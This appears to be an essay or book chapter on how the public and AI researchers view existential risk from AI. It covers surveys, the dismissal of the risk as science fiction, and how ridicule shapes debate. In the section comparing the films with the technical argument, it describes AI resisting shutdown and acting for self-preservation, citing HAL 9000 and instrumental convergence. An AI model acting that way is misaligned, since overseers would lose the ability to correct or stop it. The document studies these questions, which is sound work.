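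Roser compares general attitudes to AI in five surveys from 2026, all with random samples. Each found more people negative than positive, though the size of the gap depended on which answers the survey offered. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac's question in March had no middle answer, and 55 percent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. By September the share expecting more harm was 53 percent, so the warnings about rogue agents had not visibly changed people's general opinion of AI.

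People also want more restraint. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Neither result measures how many people believe there is a risk of extinction from AI.

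Most of this evidence is American, and the United States is unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

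### Agreeing with a worry and raising it

In the poll that Jain reports, only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, which means that only about 2 percent thought it likely and listed AI. Jain's headline goes too far in saying that the quarter "don't care", because a question that ranks issues can't show indifference to any of them. A voter with two choices may pick the cost of living and health care because those affect this month's bills, or because no candidate offers a policy on extinction.

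People's agreement with a worry that a pollster suggests is weak evidence of what they will act on, as the low ranking shows. The same gap appeared among researchers. Many gave extinction a substantial probability when AI Impacts asked about it, but few named it when the London team let them write down any worry they liked. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the London question was fully open, whereas the voters were ranking political issues.

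The public also resembles the researchers in worrying more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Malicious use and misuse were likewise the two most common worries in the London survey, well ahead of alignment and control. Still, a third of the public is a large share for a danger that many people regarded as fiction a few years ago, and some of the 52 percent may fear agents nearly as much.

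### Where researchers and the public differ

Researchers are much more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers several questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. Nine percent of researchers and 28 percent of the public thought the risks were greater.

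Fifteen percent of the public and 4 percent of researchers chose none of those answers. Among people who did choose one, the shares are about 91 percent of researchers and 67 percent of the public, so uncertainty explains some of the gap but not most of it. Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises a *Nature* article about the survey, reports that 54 percent of researchers but only 13 percent of the public saw more benefits than risks. Most of the public's 57 percent therefore thought the benefits and risks were about balanced.

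Researchers and the public gave similar answers when asked how AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Both groups most often chose disinformation (77 percent of researchers and 68 percent of the public), the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers. Respondents chose from a list, and the question focused on everyday life, so the answers don't show whether the two groups agree about extinction.

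The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, although the London team checked its British respondents separately and found no substantial differences. The surveys were up to a year apart, and both are now old. The public has become more negative since, at least in the United States. In 2021, Pew found about two people who were more concerned than excited for each one who was more excited than concerned. In 2026, it found more than five.

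Luye Bao and colleagues compared 2,352 AI scientists with a sample of the public in another way. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups according to the pattern of their answers, here about risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the result:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
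| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and low benefits, as the name suggests, then about half of the scientists and 47 percent of the public saw high risks. The two groups would then differ mainly over benefits, as they did in the London survey. This makes it hard to describe the disagreement as a dispute between a frightened public and calm experts.

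A comparison Pew published in 2025 fits the same pattern. Of 1,013 AI experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Yet both groups worried more that government would regulate AI too little than too much, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

### What researchers think the public gets wrong

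Despite this overlap, many researchers think that worry about AI comes largely from misunderstanding. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI" were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues report that 11 percent answered "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent", for a total of 55 percent, down from 59 percent in 2022. Another 29 percent said "somewhat", and 17 percent said "not much" or "hardly at all".

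The question is vague about both the people and the concerns. It doesn't mention extinction, and "people" could mean newspaper readers or safety researchers. Grace and colleagues say only that the answers "may reflect" a view that the general public misunderstands AI. Grace (2017) made the same point about an earlier round, in which most of 118 respondents also blamed misunderstanding. Those respondents might have been thinking of Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals or of reporters' stories about killer sex robots. Any mistakes in Russell's argument are unlikely to be the same as those in the stories.

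Seventy-four people in that earlier round explained what they thought others got wrong. As Grace paraphrases them, many of their answers amounted to the complaint that the impressive examples in the news were a large fraction of everything AI could do, that systems failed at slight variations of the same tasks, and that nobody knew how to build general AI. That was a fair criticism of anyone who expected human-level machines within a few years of 2016. But it is a poor guide to what the 671 respondents meant in 2023, when their colleagues had just moved their forecasts thirteen years earlier, and an even worse guide to what researchers would say now.

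Grace suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. Researchers often assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they conclude that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon, and they dispute that forecast. But the worried person may share their forecast and think that preparation takes decades.

The London survey found a similar attitude towards the public. When researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, 5.4 percent named public misunderstanding of AI and 3.4 percent named existential risk. One respondent regretted that people could not see that current AI "is not intelligent". *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's full report, concludes that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, attributing public attitudes to a lack of knowledge. They wanted the public to be involved once the technology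 exists, not earlier, when researchers choose its direction.

Researchers who believe that the public misunderstands AI do not necessarily believe that people worry about it too much. People can also misunderstand a chatbot by trusting it too much, and 3 percent of the London respondents named uncritical use as their main worry. The survey asked separately whether the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree.

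### How the belief could affect the argument

Suppose Ruth, the speech-recognition researcher, reads about the Quinnipiac poll. She already thinks that public fear of AI comes from misunderstanding, caused partly by films. Because 73 percent of the public seems to accept the argument for existential risk, she dismisses it as another misunderstanding and never reads Carlsmith.

Part of Ruth's reasoning is sound. If the public would be just as worried whether or not AI were dangerous, its worry is not evidence of danger. Suppose she had put the risk at 5 percent and raised it to 8 after seeing how many people were concerned. Once she decides that their concern comes from misunderstanding, she should go back to 5.

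She has no reason to go below 5 percent. To drop to 2 percent, she would have to think the public is about two and a half times as likely to worry if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, which few people would defend. People who discount an argument because of who believes it are usually treating uninformative beliefs as evidence against the argument.

Ruth might reply that she has no time to read every argument and has to skip some on thin evidence, just as physicists do not study each new design for a perpetual-motion machine. This defence is reasonable for claims that only outsiders make. But Turing and Wiener made the claim about AI risk long before the public took it up, and more than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey, who can hardly all have misunderstood AI research, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

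Researchers in science studies, who study science as a social institution, object to Ruth's assumption that public fear comes from misunderstanding. O'Donovan and colleagues write that scientists and policymakers have commonly blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has shown this explanation to be flawed. They cite the sociologist Brian Wynne's work on public trust in science. People also judge who controls a technology and whether those people are trustworthy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and teaching people how neural networks work would not address that distrust.

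In two polls, people more familiar with AI were also more likely to be concerned about it ending humanity. In 2023 YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often had this concern, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 American adults in which 36 percent of all respondents had this concern, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of public opinion research, found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can be more concerned about particular risks.

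This evidence is limited because using a chatbot does not teach people how engineers train one, people overrate their own knowledge, and those who are already worried may read more about AI. The objection from science studies also does not show that the public is right about extinction. A person can have good reasons to distrust AI companies without having a clear idea of how a system might escape their control. The college graduates surveyed in 2022, whose estimates fell sharply when the question's format changed, did not hold a considered view that researchers ought to defer to.

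None of these surveys shows that researchers discount the argument for existential risk because the public believes it. AI Impacts measured what researchers think of other people's concerns, and the London team measured what researchers think of the public's knowledge, but neither tested whether those opinions affect how researchers judge the argument. An experiment could test this by giving researchers the same argument and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would be told that the argument is popular with the public, another that it is popular with their colleagues, and the third nothing about who believes it. The third group is needed because, if the first group rated the argument lower than the second, the difference might come from the second group raising its rating out of respect for colleagues.

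## The comparison with science fiction

Ruth, the speech-recognition researcher, blamed films for part of the public's fear of AI. Many critics go further and dismiss existential risk itself as science fiction. They may mean that people got the idea from films, that the scenario resembles a film, or that no evidence supports it. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes a clear example of the claim that belief in AI existential risk came from films. The cryptographer Matthew Green divided the AI safety community into people concerned about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

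Researchers who mention films in surveys are usually comparing ideas about AI risk to film plots. One respondent in the London survey of 2024 worried about how people use AI for their own benefit rather than about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". HAL 9000 is the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Skynet is the military AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. O'Donovan and colleagues also quote another respondent, who complained that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". When Field asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one cited the idea that AI systems would "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies".

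These researchers reject the film version, but they may not all reject the technical argument. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's premises could still call the film version a misconception, because the premises do not involve consciousness. The quotations are individual answers chosen as examples, so they do not show how common the comparison is.

The claim about evidence also appears in Field's survey. One expert, asked what was wrong with a passage they had just read, answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

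### The dismissal step by step

Put together, the three claims make an argument:

1. The scenario in which humanity loses control of AI resembles the plots of well-known films.
2. People believe in the scenario because they have seen those films.
3. Screenwriters choose plots to entertain, so a belief that comes from a film has no evidence behind it.
4. Researchers can ignore a scenario that has no evidence behind it.
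5. Researchers can therefore ignore the scenario in which humanity loses control of AI.

The scenario only partly resembles science fiction, and the resemblance alone doesn't count against it, because films also depict real dangers. *Contagion*, a 2011 film, depicted a deadly respiratory virus nine years before the pandemic of 2020.

The second premise is historically doubtful. Turing's remark of 1951 and Wiener's warning of 1960 both came before HAL and Skynet. The researcher I. J. Good, who had already written about an intelligence explosion, influenced *2001* by advising its director, Stanley Kubrick, on the film's computers.

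Still, fiction may have influenced researchers as well. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy their makers, appeared three decades before Turing's remark. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, held jointly with a Cambridge research centre. It mentions unpublished work on the literary influences behind Turing's best-known essay, and interview-style research suggesting that science fiction significantly influences AI researchers, including their choice of career. If an early love of science fiction discredited a researcher's opinion, it would discredit the opinions of many optimists as well as those of worried researchers.

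The third premise is mistaken because where an idea came from is separate from what supports it now. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, but pointing to the novel could not have refuted the physics.

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) offers a more careful version of this premise. Agar and Vilaça distinguish two causes of changes in how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a new climate report. An extrinsic cause, such as a film with attractive actors, affects people's worry without giving them any evidence. Agar and Vilaça suggest that ChatGPT's abilities gave people reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, and that Skynet's "charisma" made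 them worry more than those abilities justified.

The distinction is useful, but it does not show that people now worry too much. Agar and Vilaça did not measure how much of the increase came from films, and they deliberately do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, nobody can say how much worry is right. They accept that a film could bring people who worry too little about climate change closer to the level of concern the evidence supports. Films could do the same for concern about AI.

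The fourth premise is the most serious. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the reasoning of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, need extraordinary proof and cannot be tested. Those objections would be just as strong if there were no films about robots. A researcher who thinks the evidence is poor can say so directly, and the other side can then answer with evidence.

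### Why a story's existence is not evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new information, shows what someone should conclude from the existence of films about AI takeover. Let R be the claim that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and let S be the fact that writers have produced popular stories about one. Then:

P(R given S) = P(S given R) × P(R) ÷ [P(S given R) × P(R) + P(S given not-R) × P(not-R)]

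Suppose Ruth gives R a probability of 5 percent before she thinks about films. She also thinks writers were 90 percent likely to produce such stories whether or not the catastrophe is coming. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The bottom is 0.045 plus 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.9. Her updated probability is 0.045 ÷ 0.9, or 5 percent, the same as before. Any other nonzero figure would give the same result, as long as it was the same in both cases.

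There are good reasons to think the two figures are nearly equal. The Royal Society points out that storytelling favours conflict and that a story about a perfect world is dull. Studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. People told such stories long before anyone could have had evidence about AI. In Greek legend, for example, the bronze automaton Talos patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at invaders.

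The figures may not be exactly equal, since some writers consult scientists. If real dangers lead scientists to give warnings, and those warnings lead to films, the films are slightly more likely when the danger is real. If they are 10 percent more likely in that case, Ruth's estimate should rise from 5 to about 5.5 percent. But if she has already taken the scientists' warnings into account, raising her estimate because of the films would count those warnings twice.

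The same calculation applies to people who cite films in support of the risk. Someone who argues that AI will turn on humanity because Skynet did has given no reason to raise the estimate above 5 percent. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would cause extinction. According to this critique, the book relies on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables, and one of its three parts consists entirely of a story about an AI called Sable.

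If a reader can't see how software could harm anyone, a story with one coherent example is enough to show that it could. But the story doesn't show that the example is likely, and its details may make it feel more believable even though they make it less probable. For example, an AI is less likely to steal money, hire a laboratory and release a virus than to cause a catastrophe in some way.

Films may also have distorted Ruth's 5 percent before she began the calculation. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls this the "good-story bias". If people judge what is realistic partly by what they have seen on screen, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good entertainment. When they notice the bias, they should lower that probability.

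Bostrom argued that this bias makes sudden extinction seem more far-fetched than it is, although the bias seems to favour the sceptics. Stories sell when human heroes fight off robot warriors, and hardly any films show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Correcting for the bias would make exciting disasters seem less likely and dull ones more likely, and Bostrom thought it might even raise the total probability of disaster. Ruth should therefore think a robot war less likely than it feels and a quiet loss of control more likely, but she can't work out from the bias alone whether the total should go up or down.

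### The films and the technical argument

The films share one important feature with the technical argument, a machine that resists being switched off. Most of the films' other features are unnecessary to the argument, and one contradicts it.

| Feature | Skynet | HAL 9000 | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Becomes "self-aware" | Calls itself conscious | No |
| Malice | Treats all humans as enemies | Little sign of it | No, conflicting goals are enough |
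| Robot bodies | Commands armed robots | Runs a spaceship | No, but it needs some means of affecting the world |
| Sudden revolt | Launches missiles soon after waking | Turns on the crew during one voyage | No, control could slip away slowly |
| Resistance to shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the version about power-seeking |
| Human victory | The resistance wins the war | An astronaut disconnects it | No, people must fail |

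Consciousness is the easiest science-fiction feature to remove from the argument, which requires a system that plans and acts but not one that has experiences. A chess program can take its opponent's queen without, as far as anyone knows, experiencing anything. So to reject the argument, an expert who thinks machines will never be conscious still has to say which of the five premises is false.

Malice matters just as little. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, as saying that real AI systems "have no malevolence". She accepts the risk but rejects the film version, and the two positions are compatible. Even Skynet may be less spiteful than people remember. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project that uses decisions from fiction to improve the behaviour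 of robots, lists Skynet's primary motivation as its own survival, along with a mistaken conclusion that humans are inherently hostile.

Robots have bodies in films mainly for practical reasons. The Royal Society notes that film and television need something to show, and that the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to give it a human form. A real system could act without a body, through computer networks or by paying and persuading people. The argument for existential risk does require the system to have some way to act, and a sceptic can reasonably ask what that would be.

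The suddenness of the revolt also comes from the films. As Agar and Vilaça recall, in the second *Terminator* film Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 and then launches nuclear weapons at Russia. Some researchers expect AI to improve very quickly, but the argument does not depend on this. Critch and Krueger's account, for example, involves no moment of revolt.

The films conflict with the argument's conclusion that people will not regain control. Skynet loses its war against humanity, and the surviving astronaut disables HAL by removing its memory modules. A viewer who takes the films as a guide to the danger might therefore come away too hopeful.

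Resistance to shutdown is the one feature that the films got roughly right, and it deserves more attention than it gets when people laugh at the comparison. HAL learns that the crew intend to disconnect it and, on the usual reading, kills them to protect the mission, which is close to instrumental convergence. In Field's survey, 51 percent of experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI.

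Field suggests that experts are unfamiliar with the technical literature partly because public discussion presents "cartoonish" versions of it, such as the Terminator. This is plausible but untested. The survey did not ask where the experts first encountered the idea, and they may be unfamiliar with the literature simply because it lies outside their specialities.

### What fiction does to belief

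The dismissal assumes that films strongly influence what people believe about AI. The best-known test of this is Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's 2018 study on autonomous weapons, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots". Young and Carpenter, who describe the study on the political science website Good Authority, asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that they had films in mind, and the rest answered afterwards. The experiment also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" itself changed opinions.

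Neither the phrase nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter found this only among the keenest fans.

The order of the questions was random, so the experiment is good evidence about the effect of a reminder, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of watching films, because people chose what to watch. People who enjoy stories about dangerous robots may already have disliked autonomous weapons. Decades of exposure could also have affected everyone in the sample, including those who were not reminded. An autonomous weapon that obeys its commander is also a different danger from an AI that escapes control.

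*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although conventional wisdom had predicted that they would. The results do not show that dystopian fiction makes people think a disaster is more likely.

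Interviews help explain how people can borrow images from films without believing the plots. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty mentioned science fiction before being asked about it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, while six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought films exaggerate problems that could be real in a milder form.

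Of the eight students who denied that science fiction had influenced them, seven had brought it up themselves. They may still be right, because someone can use *The Matrix* as shorthand without being influenced by it. The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. If that pattern holds more widely, the claim that people's fears come from films was more accurate in 2021 than it is now.

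Some also worry that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from present harms. The Royal Society warned in 2018 that false fears could misdirect public debate, and Agar and Vilaça argue that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that fear of Skynet leaves less for climate change. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related idea in 2025, in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, according to Neuroscience News. The University of Zurich reports that people who had encountered apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as alert to its present dangers. The experiments compared only worries about AI, so such warnings could still reduce concern about other subjects, such as the climate.

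None of these studies tested machine learning researchers. Vicsek and Pinter excluded students of science and engineering, and the experiments recruited members of the public or other non-specialists. In 2018 the Royal Society called for a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers, because the existing work was only qualitative. In the closest experiment, Field gave AI experts one of four passages at random, including a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and found no clear difference between the passages' effects. But Aschenbrenner's text is an essay rather than fiction, and only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per passage, which is too few to detect a modest effect.

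### The case for vivid stories

Some people who work on AI risk want more stories about AI, but different ones. Javorsky complains that every early article about her institute's work on AI "had a Terminator in it", but she also says, "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." Her institute has run competitions in which writers and technologists invent detailed futures with AI, most of them hopeful. The Royal Society suggests that researchers can use a familiar film to start a conversation, then explain what is implausible about it and what the research is like.

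Experimental evidence supports the idea that vividness helps with unfamiliar risks. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised scenarios, written with the help of AI, that made distant policy risks feel close. Compared with an ordinary written scenario, they shifted people's attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect, and their attitudes to science funding by only 0.16. One explanation is that people already had settled opinions about science funding but few about satellites.

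Neither topic was AI risk, but the comparison suggests who might respond to a vivid story about it. A first-year student who has never considered AI risk is roughly like the people asked about satellites, while a professor who has argued about it for ten years is more like those asked about science funding. The experiment is also uncomfortable for advocates of storytelling, because the method doesn't depend on the risk being real, and a vivid scenario about an imaginary danger might have worked just as well.

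A badly chosen story can also make a risk easier to dismiss. Many of Vicsek and Pinter's students placed the events of science fiction one or two centuries away, which removed any reason to act now. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter infer that people may dismiss real concerns because the concerns resemble film plots. The ridicule that researchers expect from colleagues could add to this problem.

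HAL is probably a better starting point than Skynet for explaining the technical argument. A lecturer could show the scene in which HAL refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship, and ask students why a computer that hates nobody would do so. HAL refuses because the crew plan to disconnect it, which would stop it from completing the mission. The scene introduces instrumental convergence without involving a robot army. The lecturer would still have to explain that the argument does not depend on HAL's apparent consciousness, and that real systems might be harder to unplug.

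## Ridicule and professional reputation

Ridicule, such as comparing a view to a film plot, signals that the view is not worth discussing. Unlike an objection, it gives no reason to reject the view, but it can still end the conversation.

Suppose Ruth says at lunch that she finds the argument for existential risk plausible. One colleague replies that engineers would notice a dangerous system long before it became powerful. Another asks whether she has bought a bunker yet. Ruth can consider the point about engineers and may decide it is right. The bunker joke contains no argument, but she can infer from it what this colleague will think of her if she raises the subject again.

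Many real remarks mix ridicule with objection. To separate them, take out the joke and see whether a reason is left.

### How ridicule could reduce uptake

Ridicule could make researchers fear for their careers. Suppose Ruth, who works on speech recognition, comes up for tenure in two years, when her department will ask senior people in her field to assess her work. If she suspects that one of them finds AI existential risk silly, she has a reason to avoid the subject whether or not the argument for it is sound. Expecting to be punished is enough to give her that reason, even if nobody would punish her.

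Ridicule could also mislead people into thinking their colleagues are unconcerned. If everyone who worries keeps quiet, each of them hears only the jokes and concludes that nobody else worries. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could affect Ruth even after she had tenure, because she sensibly treats other experts' opinions as evidence. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. If Ruth thinks only 2 percent did, she will probably take the argument less seriously than if she knew the real figure.

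AI researchers misjudge each other's views on some subjects. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed computational linguists and also asked them to predict how the group as a whole would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that benchmarks are useful and that scaling up existing methods can solve real problems. The errors Michael and colleagues highlighted did not concern catastrophe, so they show only that such mistakes are possible in this field.

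Ridicule can help settle what counts as serious science. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists set their work apart from activities they consider unscientific. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who contrasted science with religion to win more authority for science. A machine learning researcher does boundary-work by saying that extinction is a subject for philosophers and film-makers. If reviewers and hiring committees accept that boundary, they may dismiss work on the subject without finding a mistake in it.

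Drawing a boundary can be fair, since every field has to exclude something, and people can do it politely and with reasons. For example, the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". Such a distinction makes it easier to work on safety without seeming to predict the end of the world, but it may also make the existential-risk argument look less respectable than the rest of the subject.

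### A threshold example

Small differences in people's willingness to speak can have large effects. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with an example about riots that applies equally well to worried researchers. Suppose all 100 people in a department privately worry about AI. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak up before they will. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99.

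The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first. One speaker is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to speak, two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

Now suppose that a joke makes the person with a threshold of 1 slightly more cautious, raising their threshold to 2. The person with a threshold of 0 still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak, so nobody else does. This happens even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

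The members of the two departments hold exactly the same opinions about AI. However, a visitor who counted the people who spoke up would think that everyone in the original department was worried, and that only one eccentric person was worried in the more cautious department.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real people listen more to some colleagues than to others and consider arguments as well as how many people hold a view. The process also works whether or not the worry is justified, so a false alarm can spread in the same way if people will repeat a fashionable opinion they don't hold.

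### Overpopulation on Mars

One of the best-known jokes about AI risk comes from Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and worked at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu. In Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng responded to warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking by saying that he saw no "realistic path" from the technology he was working on to such an outcome. In a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", and added that nobody had landed there yet.

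Ng argued that AI at the time was very limited, so it was too early to worry, which is a claim people can test. His comparison to overcrowding on Mars also makes the worry sound absurd, because nobody would spend a career on that problem. Readers of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about whether he meant to ridicule the worry. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter concluded that he did, because he had chosen a problem that it would be absurd to work on. Others read him as saying only that he did not know how to do useful work on AI risk.

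Ng kept using the line but changed the worry he applied it to. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him applying it to "killer robots". An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reports that he applied it to "evil AI killer robots" and said there was no clear path to AI becoming sentient. The argument for existential risk doesn't require robots or sentience, so these later versions answered it less well than his original one did.

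The original objection also depended on how limited AI was at the time. Someone who accepted it in 2015 for that reason should have reconsidered as AI improved. But progress in AI gave no reason to reconsider to people who remembered only that serious people laugh at the subject, because what they remembered included no claim about AI's abilities. If ridicule does reduce uptake, its effect may therefore last longer than that of the objection that came with it.

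### The 2016 poll

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses (41 percent). Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent answered "in more than 25 years", and 25 percent answered "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore not a threat.

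The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unconcerned. By the same reasoning, they wrote, people should ignore any danger from climate change more than 25 years away. They added that Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 had replied, however, so that survey was not strong evidence about the field either.

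Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. Most of the fellows who answered the poll did not expect superintelligence soon, which is compatible with any opinion about its dangers. But a researcher who saw only the headline would have concluded that distinguished colleagues were unconcerned, and might have kept quiet as a result.

The article also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for including the remark but continued to defend the poll as useful data, an argument that did not depend on the insult.

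Others tried to correct the impression that no respected researcher was worried. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, answered one sceptic's list of authorities with a list of prominent professors and industrial scientists who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about superintelligence arriving soon. Such a list can reassure someone who fears looking foolish, but it doesn't measure how common the worry is, because its compiler looked for people who had it.

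### The statement of May 2023

The one-sentence statement on extinction, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI. The statement was meant to make this easier and to show how many experts shared the concern.

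The format suited that aim because the signatures appeared together, so nobody had to speak first. The statement was also only one sentence long, so signatories could disagree about everything else. In the threshold example, a joint statement would need to bring in only one of the 99 silent people. There would then be two speakers, so both people with a threshold of 2 would join in, and eventually everyone else would too.

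It is hard to tell how much difference the statement made, because the subject was already becoming respectable. *Why Worry?*, by the editors of the magazine Asterisk, says that in January 2023 they expected to struggle to convince anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". It describes a "vibe shift" over the next few months, in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly stated their concern. Hinton began his warnings several weeks before the statement appeared.

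Public talk of extinction grew enormously between 2022 and October 2023, but researchers' estimates of the risk in the AI Impacts surveys did not rise. One explanation is that more of the worried researchers had become willing to speak. Another is that journalists began asking about extinction after the release of ChatGPT, which few of them had done before. A few famous people may also have changed their minds, which would hardly affect the median of thousands of responses.

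CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had signed the March letter calling for a pause but did not sign the statement on extinction. Marcus asked why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology at all. He was questioning the signatories' consistency, and those who ran AI companies owed him an answer.

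### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

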